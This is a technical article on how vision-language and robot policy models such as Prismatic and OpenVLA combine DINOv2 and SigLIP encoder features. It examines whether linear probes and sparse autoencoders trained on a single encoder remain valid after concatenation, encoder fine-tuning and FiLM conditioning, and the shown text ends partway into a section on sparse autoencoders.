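# Fusing two vision encoders by concatenation, interleaving or cross-attention, and whether single-encoder probes still apply

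## Vision encoders, projectors, probes and sparse autoencoders

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes image features as input tokens alongside text. The features come from a vision encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into one feature vector per patch. For some years most open VLMs used a single encoder, usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. Many newer VLMs, and the robot policies built on them, use two or more, because encoders with different training tend to be good at different things. Designers can merge the features by joining the encoders' vectors patch by patch, putting both sets of tokens into one longer sequence, or using attention to add information from one encoder's tokens to the other's.

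Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study what a single encoder's features contain. A probe is a simple classifier or regressor that predicts one concept from the features. An SAE breaks each feature vector into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Whether a tool built for one encoder still works in a robot policy that combines that encoder with another depends on how the designers merged the features, whether later training changed the encoder, and where in the model the researcher applies the tool.

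### From an image to the language model

A vision transformer, the kind of network behind most current encoders, cuts an image into square patches. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a kitchen table, cut into patches 14 pixels on a side, gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. A linear layer turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and a stack of further layers updates all 256 vectors. In each of these layers, a self-attention step mixes into every vector a weighted average of information from the others, and a feedforward step then processes each vector separately. The resulting vector for each patch, called a "patch feature", can therefore contain information from anywhere in the image. The feature at the position of a cup, for example, describes the cup but also carries some information about the rest of the table.

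*Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the pipeline. The encoder outputs one vector per image patch. A small network called a projector maps each vector separately to the width of the language model's token embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. The language model then processes these image tokens and the text prompt's embeddings as one sequence. Training minimises −log p(answer | image, prompt), the usual next-token loss. This loss does not reward the projector for keeping features in a form that an existing probe could read.

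A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that developers have trained further to output robot actions. It processes images much as a VLM does. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a well-known open example with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained a Prismatic VLM on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. At each step, the model receives a camera image and an instruction, and it outputs seven numbers that set the arm's next movement. Because a language model produces tokens, the developers divided each number's range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins and replaced the 256 least used vocabulary entries with these bins. Some other VLAs output continuous actions instead. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces OpenVLA's output layer with a four-layer network to do this, and the model in *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) uses a separate transformer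 attached to the VLM.

### DINOv2 and SigLIP

OpenVLA inherits two encoders from Prismatic, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and they are the pair that matters most here.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images, with no text, using two main objectives. In the first, a "student" network receives one crop of an image and has to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives a different crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In the second, the student receives an image with some patches masked out and has to match the teacher's output at those patches. This second objective trains the patch vectors directly, so removing it hurt segmentation more than classification. Accuracy on ImageNet classification fell from 85.8 to 85.3, while the segmentation score on ADE20k, a dataset of labelled scenes, fell from 47.1 to 44.2. Oquab and colleagues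 argued against training on captions because a caption only approximates what is in an image, so the model may not learn fine pixel-level information.

In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained SigLIP's image and text networks together on captioned images. Each image gets one vector x and each caption one vector y, and the pair gets a score t(x·y) + b, where t and b are learned numbers. The loss treats every possible pairing in a batch as a separate yes-or-no decision about whether the caption belongs to the image. CLIP's older loss instead trains the networks to pick out each image's caption from the whole batch. Both losses use one vector for the whole image, so they train the patch vectors only indirectly.

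*DINOv3* (2025) compares DINOv2 with SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, using linear probes on frozen encoders. DINOv2 did better on ADE20k segmentation (49.5 to 42.7) and indoor depth estimation (an error of 0.372 against 0.494). SigLIP 2 did better at recognising objects in ObjectNet's deliberately awkward photographs (78.6% to 66.4%). The original SigLIP, which OpenVLA uses, probably trails DINOv2 by more on the spatial tasks, since *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains over it in localisation and dense prediction.

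DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 both encode depth and object category, in different amounts, so the common summary "DINOv2 for space, SigLIP for meaning" is a bit too neat. In the same comparison, DINOv2 also did better at telling plant and animal species apart (86.1% to 82.7% on iNaturalist 2021) and at finding other photographs of the same landmark (58.2 to 25.1 on a set of Oxford buildings, 84.6 to 60.9 on one from Paris). SigLIP 2 has a higher depth error than DINOv2, but its depth estimates are still useful. Because the two encoders carry overlapping information, any probe on the fused features is harder to interpret.

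Designers combine caption-trained encoders with DINOv2 because it seems to help. Karamcheti and colleagues found that encoders trained on captions made much better VLMs than DINOv2 did alone, yet adding DINOv2 to SigLIP improved results across the board, with gains of 5 to 10% on localisation and on harder tests such as spatial reasoning. They hypothesise that DINOv2 supplies low-level spatial properties that SigLIP's more semantic features lack. Not every such pairing helps, however. DINOv2 with CLIP gave no significant gain and did worse at reading text in images.

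### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear probe its name. They froze a trained network, took the features at one layer, and fitted a linear classifier to predict a label from them. For a single concept the probe is just

score = w·x + b

where x is the feature vector, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant. A high score means the concept is present. The probe never changes the network; Alain and Bengio compare it to a thermometer.

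Oquab and colleagues fitted a depth probe on DINOv2 by dividing the range of depths into 256 bins and training one linear layer to assign each patch to a bin. On the NYU indoor dataset, the largest DINOv2 reached an error of 0.344, against 0.541 for a large CLIP-style encoder. The probe's input was the patch vector joined to the class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image. For the largest model, this input has 3,072 numbers instead of the patch vector's 1,536, so the probe cannot be reused on patch vectors alone.

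A probe needs labels, and it finds only the concept its author had in mind. SAEs need no labels. They came to encoders from work on language models, where Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used them against a problem called superposition: a network seems to store more concepts than it has coordinates, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. This is workable as long as only a few concepts are active at once. An SAE tries to find the directions. In the common TopK form it computes

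z = TopK(Ex + c), x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here E and c are the learned weights of the SAE's own encoder. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which gives the sparse code z. The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary atoms, and there are usually many more of them than coordinates in x. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Cunningham and colleagues used an older variant that replaces TopK with a penalty on the total size of the code.

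*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published dictionary for DINOv2. It has 32,000 atoms, with an average of 8 active per token, and was trained on 1.4 million ImageNet images using a mid-sized DINOv2 with 768 coordinates per token. The reconstruction captured more than 88% of the variance. Some atoms respond to the borders of objects and others to depth cues. Another family fires everywhere in an image except on a particular object, and classifiers use it heavily. An earlier dictionary of 16,000 atoms, in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), has atoms for animals' ears and cheeks and others for the lower regions of birds, zebras and aeroplanes. *SPG* (Nanaumi, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with k = 32, trained on the final layer of DINOv3, to find defects in manufactured parts.

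Substituting a dictionary's reconstruction into the formula for a probe gives a score of approximately the sum of zⱼ(w·dⱼ) over the active atoms, plus b. Fel and colleagues used this to measure which atoms matter for which task. They also doubt that single directions can represent every concept, and suggest that DINOv2 may encode some concepts as bounded regions of feature space. If so, a dictionary is an approximation even for the encoder it was trained on.

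Both tools depend heavily on the coordinates of the activations they were trained on. Shuffling the entries of x loses no information, but w then multiplies the wrong numbers. Corresponding neurons in two separately trained copies of a network can have entirely different roles, as Alain and Bengio note, so a probe trained on one would output noise on the other. Reuse is plausible in VLMs only because their builders start from the same public encoder weights that the probe's author used.

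A probe's error also depends on the layer it is trained on. Alain and Bengio trained a separate probe after each block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. A VLM that takes its image features from an encoder's second-to-last layer needs a probe trained on that layer.

Changes in feature statistics can also affect probes and SAEs. If every feature vector shifts by δ, every probe score shifts by w·δ, and a threshold that used to separate cups from non-cups may now be in the wrong place. With a TopK SAE the change can be more abrupt, because modestly rescaling some coordinates can alter which atoms make the top k. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) had already trained SAEs on CLIP's class tokens at several layers, including layer 22, but trained new ones on patch tokens to intervene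 on patch tokens at that layer.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the seed. Average agreement between dictionaries was 0.16 across all 4,096 atoms, where 1 would mean identical atoms, and 0.92 among the 512 most active atoms, which carry about 99% of the total activation. A rare atom's absence from a fused model is therefore weak evidence of a change, since the atom might also be missing from a second run on the original encoder. Their SAEs also take one vector per image as input, whereas the VLMs described above take patches.

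### Three senses of "separable"

"Separable" can refer to at least three different properties of the two encoders' features after fusion, and a fused representation can have some of them and lack others.

A coordinate or token position is traceable if it can be assigned to one encoder. In OpenVLA, every coordinate of the concatenated vector is traceable, with 1,024 coming from DINOv2 and 1,152 from SigLIP. An encoder's features are recoverable if they can be computed from the fused representation. A fusion is additive if its output is a sum of one term per encoder, where each term depends only on that encoder.

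Suppose each encoder outputs a single number, p from the first and q from the second. The table shows some ways to fuse them, with values for p = 3 and q = 1.

| Fused output | Value | Traceable | Recoverable | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, q) | (3, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| (\|p\|, \|q\|) | (3, 1) | yes | no | yes |
| (p + q, p − q) | (4, 2) | no | yes | yes |
| p + q | 4 | no | no | yes |
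| (p + q, (p − q)³) | (4, 8) | no | yes | no |

With absolute values, each coordinate comes from one known encoder, but the signs are lost. With the sum and difference, both coordinates mix the two encoders, but half their total is exactly p. The sum alone is only additive. The last row is recoverable but has neither of the other properties. The cube root of 8 is 2, and solving p + q = 4 and p − q = 2 gives p = 3. A fusion can't be fully traceable without being additive, so the table has no such row. If every coordinate depends on only one encoder, the output is automatically a sum of one part per encoder.

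The last row also shows that a linear probe can fail to read out recoverable information exactly. All the information about p is there, but recovering it requires a cube root, which a linear probe cannot compute, so no choice of w and b gives p exactly.

Additivity matters for a different experiment, encoder masking, in which a researcher replaces one encoder's output with zeros or its mean to see how much the model relies on it. In the bare sum, setting q to zero lowers the output by q, whatever p is. In the last row, adding q = 1 raises the second coordinate from 8 to 27 when p = 3, but only from 0 to 1 when p = 1, so the second encoder's contribution depends on the first encoder's output.

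### Unchanged, converted and retrained probes

People tend to use "transferring" for three quite different things a researcher can do with an old probe.

The simplest option is to apply the probe unchanged, with the same w and b. This requires feature statistics close to the original ones, and either a traceable block of coordinates or access to the encoder's output before fusion. The study of CLIP SAEs applied an SAE this way in LLaVA, a VLM whose only encoder is CLIP. It inserted its layer-22 SAE between CLIP and the projector, fixed one atom's activation at a chosen value for every image token, and passed on the reconstruction. This made LLaVA's answers mention or omit the atom's concept without any change to the model's weights. The result is good evidence that an encoder's dictionary can stay meaningful inside a VLM, but the study did not test fusion with a second encoder.

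If the fused vector is y = Mx for a known invertible matrix M, a probe w on x can be converted to the probe M⁻ᵀw on y, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of M. Because w·x = (M⁻ᵀw)·y, the converted probe gives exactly the old scores, and it needs no labels. In the table's third row, the probe for p changes from weights (1, 0) to (½, ½). An SAE converts similarly: each atom dⱼ becomes Mdⱼ, the encoder weights E become EM⁻¹, and the sparse codes don't change. Real projectors contain nonlinear steps, so no single matrix M can convert a probe or SAE across them.

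Retraining keeps the concept and the labels but fits new weights on the fused features. This option is the most likely to produce a working probe, but it is the least informative about the old one. A retrained probe that works shows that the fused features contain the concept in a linearly readable form, but not which encoder supplied it. A depth probe retrained on DINOv2 and SigLIP together may draw on both, since both encode depth. To find the source, a researcher has to fit the probe on one encoder's coordinates alone, or mask the other encoder and measure how far the score falls.

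## Channel concatenation in Prismatic and OpenVLA

Channel concatenation, the simplest way to merge two encoders, joins their vectors end to end for every image patch. Karamcheti and colleagues chose it for Prismatic because it leaves the number of image tokens unchanged. OpenVLA also uses it because it was built on a published Prismatic model, Toyota Research Institute's *prism-dinosiglip-224px+7b*.

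### The forward pass

OpenVLA first resizes the camera image to 224 by 224 pixels, squeezing or stretching it if it isn't square. DINOv2 and SigLIP use different pixel normalisations, so the model normalises a copy of the image for each and stacks the two copies into one array with six colour channels. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, sends the first three channels to DINOv2 and the other three to SigLIP. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) gives the array shapes that follow.

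| Stage | Shape |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 patch features | 256 × 1,024 |
| SigLIP patch features | 256 × 1,152 |
| Joined features | 256 × 2,176 |
| Projector output | 256 × 4,096 |
| Language model input, with a prompt of m tokens | (m + 256) × 4,096 |

The last width, 4,096, matches the width of the token embeddings in Llama 2 7B, OpenVLA's language model. The 256 image tokens come right after the start-of-sequence token and before the instruction. Each token in Llama 2 receives information only from earlier tokens, so OpenVLA's image tokens contain no information about the instruction at any layer of the language model.

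### Why the patch grids must match

Concatenation joins each DINOv2 vector to the SigLIP vector at the same position in the sequence, so both encoders must produce the same number of patches in the same order. The versions used here both cut the image into 14-pixel patches, which gives a 16 by 16 grid. An encoder with 16-pixel patches would produce a 14 by 14 grid from the same image, and its 196 vectors could not be matched one-to-one with the other encoder's 256. Karamcheti and colleagues left an ImageNet classifier out of their fusion experiments for this reason. A designer could fix the mismatch by giving the encoder with 16-pixel patches a 256-pixel version of the image, or by interpolating one of the grids.

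The two encoders must produce the same number of patches, and matching patches must cover the same part of the image. If one encoder received a central crop and the other the whole picture, the code would run without an error, but each joined vector would describe two different parts of the scene. OpenVLA avoids this by giving both encoders the same resized image.

### Which layer the model reads

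The OpenVLA code on Hugging Face takes patch features from the second-to-last layer of each encoder, which is layer 23 of 24 in OpenVLA's DINOv2. Karamcheti and colleagues took this choice from LLaVA. The code also drops the class token and skips the encoder's final layer normalisation.

A probe trained on an encoder's final, normalised output would therefore get features from the wrong layer and on the wrong scale, so a researcher would have to retrain it on the public encoder's features at this earlier point.

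### What a probe finds in each slice

Call the DINOv2 vector for one patch u and the SigLIP vector v. The joined vector is

y = (u, v)

and its first 1,024 coordinates are u, number for number, because joining involves no arithmetic. A DINOv2 probe can read that slice directly. Equivalently, a researcher can pad its weights w with 1,152 zeros and apply it to the whole vector:

(w, 0)·(u, v) + b = w·u + b

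The probe's score is the same as before fusion. An SAE also works as before if it takes only its own encoder's slice as input. Concatenation itself doesn't change the features that either one reads, so no experiment is needed to confirm this.

Even before concatenation, a probe applies only if it was trained on the same version of the encoder. OpenVLA uses the "large" DINOv2, which has 1,024 coordinates per patch. The 32,000-atom dictionary from Fel and colleagues takes 768 coordinates, so it does not fit. The depth probe that Oquab and colleagues fitted on the largest DINOv2 does not fit either.

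A probe trained on neatly cropped photographs may also do worse on a widescreen camera image that OpenVLA has squeezed into a square. Numerical precision differs too, since people usually run OpenVLA in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The rounding should barely change a linear probe's score, but it could change which atoms a TopK SAE selects when two are nearly tied.

Finally, the encoders' weights may have changed. Karamcheti and colleagues kept both encoders frozen in the Prismatic models they released, so the slices match the public encoders' output. OpenVLA fine-tuned both encoders on robot data. Its first slice is still exactly the output of its own DINOv2, but the weights of that DINOv2 differ from the public version's.

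### The projector has three layers

Published descriptions of the projector differ in the number of layers. Karamcheti and colleagues describe a two-layer network and write that fusing two encoders only requires a wider input. *OpenVLA* also describes two layers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, which shares an author with both papers, describes three, with GELU, a smooth nonlinear function, between them.

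The code supports three. For a model with two encoders, it builds linear layers with these widths:

2,176 → 8,704 → 4,096 → 4,096

A GELU follows each of the first two layers. For a model with one encoder, the same code builds two linear layers with one GELU between them. vLLM's separate implementation, which loads OpenVLA's published weights, has the same three layers for the fused model. The two-layer description fits the single-encoder version and was presumably carried over from it.

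The widths imply about 71 million parameters for the fused projector, compared with about 22 million for a SigLIP-only one. The difference is small in a model with 7 billion parameters, so Karamcheti and colleagues are right that the overhead is negligible. For probes, the extra layer means that two nonlinear steps separate the slices from the language model. The slices mix before the first of these steps, because each of the 8,704 units in the first layer takes a weighted sum over both. From that layer on, the architecture doesn't assign any coordinate to one encoder.

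### What DINOv2 added in Prismatic

Karamcheti and colleagues tested fusion by training 7-billion-parameter VLMs with and without DINOv2 on the same data and scoring them on 12 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks use different scales, they converted each score to the number of standard deviations from the average of all their models, then ran a one-sided significance test with a threshold of 0.01. Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP significantly improved scores (p = 0.00164), but adding it to CLIP did not (p = 0.373).

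The individual scores are more informative than the p-values. These are percentages for models that resize images as OpenVLA does:

| Benchmark | SigLIP | SigLIP + DINOv2 | CLIP | CLIP + DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (locating a described object) | 61.4 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 71.1 |
| OCID-Ref (the same, in clutter) | 41.5 | 52.8 | 44.2 | 47.7 |
| TallyQA (counting) | 65.5 | 67.6 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
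| VSR (spatial relations, true or false) | 51.5 | 51.6 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 78.8 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| TextVQA (reading text) | 54.9 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 15.7 |

With SigLIP, the gains of 5 to 10% that Karamcheti and colleagues reported from adding DINOv2 appear only on localisation. DINOv2 added 11 to 12.5 points there with this kind of resizing, and 5 to 9 points when they padded images to a square. On the harder tests, such as counting and spatial relations, it added at most 2.4 points. The VSR scores stayed close to 51.5%, about what a model gets by always giving the more common answer, so we can't tell from that benchmark whether DINOv2 helped with spatial relations.

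The localisation gain looks solid because it appeared again in 13-billion-parameter models trained on matched data, where RefCOCO accuracy rose from 59.2% with SigLIP alone to 76.6% with both encoders. The p-value deserves less weight. Karamcheti and colleagues list one model per configuration and fixed the random initialisation, so the test gives little information about how much scores vary between training runs. If the experiments used the projector in the released code, the fused models also had a deeper and wider projector than the single-encoder ones, which could account for some of the gain.

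Adding DINOv2 to CLIP had more effect than the p-value suggests, because the gains and losses largely cancel in the average. Localisation improved here too, by 3 to 6 points, but accuracy at reading text fell from 49.7% to 15.7%. DINOv2 alone scored 12.6% at reading text in a separate test at lower resolution.

The collapse is strange because the joined vector still contains CLIP's full output, which had been enough for 49.7%. The trained projector and language model failed to use it, and Karamcheti and colleagues do not explain why. A text probe on the CLIP slice would give the same scores in this model as on CLIP alone, even though the model can hardly read. A successful probe on a slice is therefore weak evidence that the language model uses the concept.

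### What DINOv2 added in OpenVLA

OpenVLA chose Prismatic after fine-tuning several VLMs to control a robot, and also found its code easy to work with. Prismatic outperformed LLaVA by roughly 10 percentage points, which the paper attributes to the fused encoders. But the two models also differ in training procedure and language model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of DINOv2.

A later ablation gives a closer comparison, using two policies trained on BridgeData V2, one of the robot datasets in OpenVLA's larger training mixture. One policy had both encoders and the other had only SigLIP. Each policy attempted eight tasks ten times each on a real robot arm, sometimes receiving half credit for partial success. The policy with both encoders scored 36.5 out of 80, or 45.6% with a standard error of 5.6 points. The SigLIP policy scored 32.5, or 40.6% with a standard error of 5.5 points.

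The standard error of the difference between the two policies is √(5.6² + 5.5²), or about 7.8 points if the trials are independent, which is larger than the observed difference of 5 points. This is a better check than whether the error bars overlap, because overlapping bars don't prove that two policies are equally good. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −10 to +20 points, so DINOv2 may have helped a lot, done nothing or hurt. Detecting a true difference of 5 points four times out of five would have taken about 1,500 trials per policy.

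The results for individual tasks are just as mixed. The policy with both encoders did better on three tasks, worse on two and the same on three. Most of its lead came from the task of putting a carrot on a plate, where it succeeded four times and the SigLIP policy succeeded once.

*OpenVLA* concludes that including DINOv2 improves performance, but adds that the benefit seems to appear only in some cases. Eighty trials per policy are too few to support the claim of a general improvement. The effect of training data was much clearer on the same tasks. The full OpenVLA, trained on the larger mixture, succeeded 76.3% of the time, about 31 percentage points more than the version trained only on BridgeData V2.

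The Prismatic results may not carry over to OpenVLA, because Prismatic tested fusion with SigLIP at 384 pixels and OpenVLA uses 224. OpenVLA compared the two sizes, found no difference in robot performance, and kept the smaller one because the larger took three times as long to train.

The ablation also doesn't show how much the finished OpenVLA relies on its DINOv2 channels, because a policy trained without DINOv2 can learn to get spatial information from SigLIP instead. Masking those channels in the finished model would test this more directly.

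### Later models

Many later robot policies use this pair of encoders. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the combination as increasingly common and lists GraspVLA, UniVLA and VLA-RL among the models that use it. It also notes that MemoryVLA builds on the 7-billion-parameter Prismatic model. Outside robotics, Moxin's 7-billion-parameter VLM is built on the Prismatic code and keeps the DINOv2 and SigLIP backbone. The pair is popular partly because teams that start from Prismatic or OpenVLA get both encoders, whether or not they have tested them against a single encoder.

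OpenVLA-OFT, the model introduced in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, keeps channel concatenation and sends every camera view through the same encoders and projector, so each view adds 256 tokens. For experiments with a two-armed robot, its developers also added a method called FiLM to every layer of both encoders. FiLM changes the features F to

(1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

where γ and β are vectors computed from the instruction and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each coordinate of the joined vector still comes from one encoder, but the encoder's output now depends on the instruction as well as the image. An old DINOv2 probe could give two different scores for the same photograph if the robot's instruction changed.

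Other prominent policies don't use a second encoder. According to Xu and colleagues, π0 and RDT-1B use SigLIP, while CombatVLA and OpenHelix take their visual features from Qwen-VL, a ready-made VLM. In *ROCKET*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2026) still treat OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 as representative VLAs, but argue that such models often lack a geometric understanding of the 3D world. To address this, they train a policy's internal image features to match those of a separate 3D vision model, which doesn't need to run when the policy controls the robot.

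TII's *SigLino* (2026) combines two kinds of features in one network by training single encoders to each imitate both SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, the successors to OpenVLA's two encoders. This avoids running two encoders, but a model that uses SigLino's own patch features has no separate DINOv3 slice for an existing probe to read.

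## Whether fine-tuning changes the encoders a probe was trained on

Robot training changed the weights of OpenVLA's DINOv2, so a probe trained on the original DINOv2 may fail on that encoder's slice of the fused features, even though every coordinate is traceable. Whether it fails depends on the direction the features moved. Movement at right angles to the probe's weights w doesn't change its output, so a large change in the features may do no harm, while a small change along w can push many patches across the probe's threshold. This movement depends entirely on training and can't be determined from the architecture.

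### Prismatic froze its encoders

Karamcheti and colleagues tested whether to freeze the CLIP encoder in their reproduction of LLaVA v1.5. When they trained CLIP along with the projector and language model, performance fell on almost all benchmarks (p = 0.00381), especially at locating described objects. They therefore kept the encoders frozen in later experiments, including those that fused DINOv2 with SigLIP.

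They suggest that the training data may have been too limited, or that learning to generate text doesn't encourage fine-grained perceptual features. They call the damage "feature collapse", though they measured benchmark scores, not the features themselves. They also tested only CLIP, so DINOv2 and SigLIP might have degraded less.

LLaVA's usual recipe also keeps CLIP frozen, which helps explain why a CLIP dictionary worked in that model without changes. Among other fused VLMs, LEO freezes its encoders, while Eagle trains them.

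### OpenVLA fine-tuned them

OpenVLA's developers made the opposite choice after an early test on a real robot arm. They took two Prismatic models, one with only SigLIP and one with only CLIP, and trained each on BridgeData V2 with the encoder either frozen or free to change. *OpenVLA* lists these successes:

| Encoder | Tasks | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Eggplant into pot, corn on plate | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
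| SigLIP | Five tasks with a choice of objects | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| CLIP | Eggplant into pot, corn on plate | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| CLIP | Five tasks with a choice of objects | not run | 11 of 20 |

The developers stopped testing some frozen policies early because the policies almost never succeeded and moved the arm erratically. On the tasks that both versions attempted, the fine-tuned policies succeeded 80.0% of the time and the frozen ones 46.7%.

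Most of that gap comes from CLIP, which OpenVLA doesn't use. With SigLIP, fine-tuning raised the total from 23 to 30 successes out of 40. The gain of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 10, so it could be due to chance. The test did not include DINOv2.

A later experiment gives better evidence for SigLIP. It adapted a SigLIP-only version of OpenVLA, already trained on a large mixture of robot data, to a different arm. Over 33 trials, the policy scored 69.7% when all its weights were trained and 47.0% when the vision encoder stayed frozen. With most of the language model frozen, training only its last layer and the token embeddings gave 30.3%, and training the vision encoder as well gave 62.1%. The parameter counts imply that this last run also trained the projector, so the encoder may not account for the whole improvement.

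Training the encoder improved scores only in familiar conditions. On setups like those in the training data, the fully trained policy scored 18.5 out of 22 and the frozen-encoder policy scored 10. With unfamiliar objects, the frozen-encoder policy did slightly better, scoring 5.5 out of 11 to the fully trained policy's 4.5. Eleven trials are too few to establish which is better with unfamiliar objects, but we would expect this pattern if the encoder had specialised in the training scenes.

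These results are all robot success rates, which show that changing the encoder can be useful but don't measure how far its features moved. The features of OpenVLA's encoders could have moved a long way, because the final training run made 27 passes through the robot data, whereas VLMs are typically trained for one or two passes through theirs.

A researcher therefore has to retest an old DINOv2 probe on OpenVLA's slice, even if it works on Prismatic's.

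Policies that other teams fine-tune from OpenVLA need their own tests. *OpenVLA* recommends doing this with LoRA, which keeps each weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it:

W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so the correction has few parameters. In the experiment above, LoRA trained 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and did about as well (68.2%). It applied corrections to every linear layer, including those in the encoder. Since a single correction can affect all of a layer's outputs, the small parameter count doesn't guarantee that the features stay close to the originals.

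### FiLM makes the features depend on the instruction

OpenVLA-OFT+ is the version of OpenVLA-OFT with FiLM in both encoders. Its developers added FiLM because policies with several cameras could rely on accidental patterns in the images and neglect the instruction. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* describes how the model averages the instruction's embeddings and how a separate linear layer for each transformer block turns this average into the scale γ and shift β. FiLM applies the same γ and β to every patch, between the block's self-attention and feedforward steps.

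FiLM acts inside every block, and later nonlinear steps transform the modified features further. Dividing each weight wᵢ of an old probe by 1 + γᵢ and adjusting the constant b therefore doesn't correct the probe for the features that the projector receives. That correction would work if FiLM acted only on the encoder's final output.

Both γ and β start near zero, so the encoders initially behave almost as they did without FiLM. Training then determines how strongly the instruction affects them. A researcher can measure this effect by encoding the same photograph with two instructions and comparing the probe's scores. Setting γ and β to zero removes the instruction's influence but does not restore the public encoder, because any changes to the ordinary weights remain.

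The standard OpenVLA-OFT policies for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, don't use FiLM, so the instruction can't affect the scores that a probe trained before fine-tuning gives on their DINOv2 slice. Fine-tuning's changes to the encoder's weights may still make those scores wrong.

### Measurements of drift

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, compared OpenVLA's internal features at three stages: the VLM before robot training, OpenVLA itself, and OpenVLA after further training on LIBERO. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of features are for the same inputs. Let X and Y hold the two sets, with one row per input, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

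CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that inputs have the same pattern of similarity to one another in both sets, up to an overall scale.

In OpenVLA, robot training mainly reorganised the image features and the joint average of image and text features, and largely preserved the text features. In π0.5, the text features changed more.

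This comparison does not isolate the encoders, because Shi and colleagues took their features from the layers of the language model. They averaged the features over the image tokens, the text tokens or both, and then averaged the CKA scores across layers. A change in the image features could have come from the encoders, the projector or the language model. The text features were stable, which weakly suggests that much of the change came from the encoders or the projector, since the same language-model weights process both kinds of token. Shi and colleagues caution that they had no random baseline and that CKA values depend on the dataset and the method of averaging.

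Even a CKA score for the DINOv2 slice alone wouldn't show whether an old probe still works. If fine-tuning rotated every feature vector the same way, CKA would stay exactly 1, because rotation preserves the similarities between inputs. But the probe would still use its old weights and could give completely wrong scores. Averaging over an image's patches can also hide local changes that would affect a depth probe.

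In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for damage from fine-tuning. They trained OpenVLA further with LoRA on 1,400 demonstrations of simulated tasks. They then fitted linear classifiers on visual features from before and after this training to recognise the categories in ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 79.88% to 77.48%.

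A fall of 2.4 percentage points suggests that most of the category information remained linearly readable. But Kachaev and colleagues fitted a new classifier for each model, so the result doesn't show how a classifier trained before fine-tuning would have performed afterwards. The comparison also starts with OpenVLA, whose encoders had already changed during its original robot training, so it doesn't measure any drift between public DINOv2 and OpenVLA.

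It is also unclear which part of the model the classifiers tested. The main text describes their inputs as patch embeddings from "intermediate visual layers", which could mean layers of the encoders or image tokens inside the language model.

Their other comparisons cover the original robot training but test more than the encoders. In one, they asked Prismatic and OpenVLA whether a particular board was present, and where, in pictures of a robot scene containing several boards. Success fell from 62% with Prismatic to 32% with OpenVLA for weather symbols and from 62% to 24% for public-information signs, but stayed at 69% for colours. Shi and colleagues warn that a VLA can fail such tests because it has lost the ability to answer in words. That is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the score for colours did not change, but the damage could still be anywhere in the model.

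Kachaev and colleagues think most of the damage from fine-tuning is in the middle and later layers of the language model. They tried to limit it by training OpenVLA to keep its features close to those of C-RADIOv3, a separate frozen vision encoder. On tests with new objects and instructions, average success was 61% when they constrained the language model's features and 55% when they constrained the encoder's. This is only indirect evidence for their view, because constraining the language model's features also trains the encoder that supplies its input.

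A new classifier trained on the constrained model's features reached 82.13% on ImageNet-100, higher than with OpenVLA's features before the extra training. But training also pushed these features to resemble C-RADIOv3's, so an old DINOv2 probe could do worse on this model even though a new probe does better.

Freezing the encoder during this second round of training was impractical because it cut success to between 1% and 5% in every test condition, compared with 23% to 81% for ordinary fine-tuning. *OpenVLA* reports a much higher 47.0% for a frozen encoder on a different robot and set of tasks, so how much freezing reduces success seems to depend heavily on the setup.

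### Sparse autoencoders on changed weights

For SAEs, the evidence from language models is partly encouraging, but it concerns pruning (setting some of a trained network's weights to zero) rather than fine-tuning.

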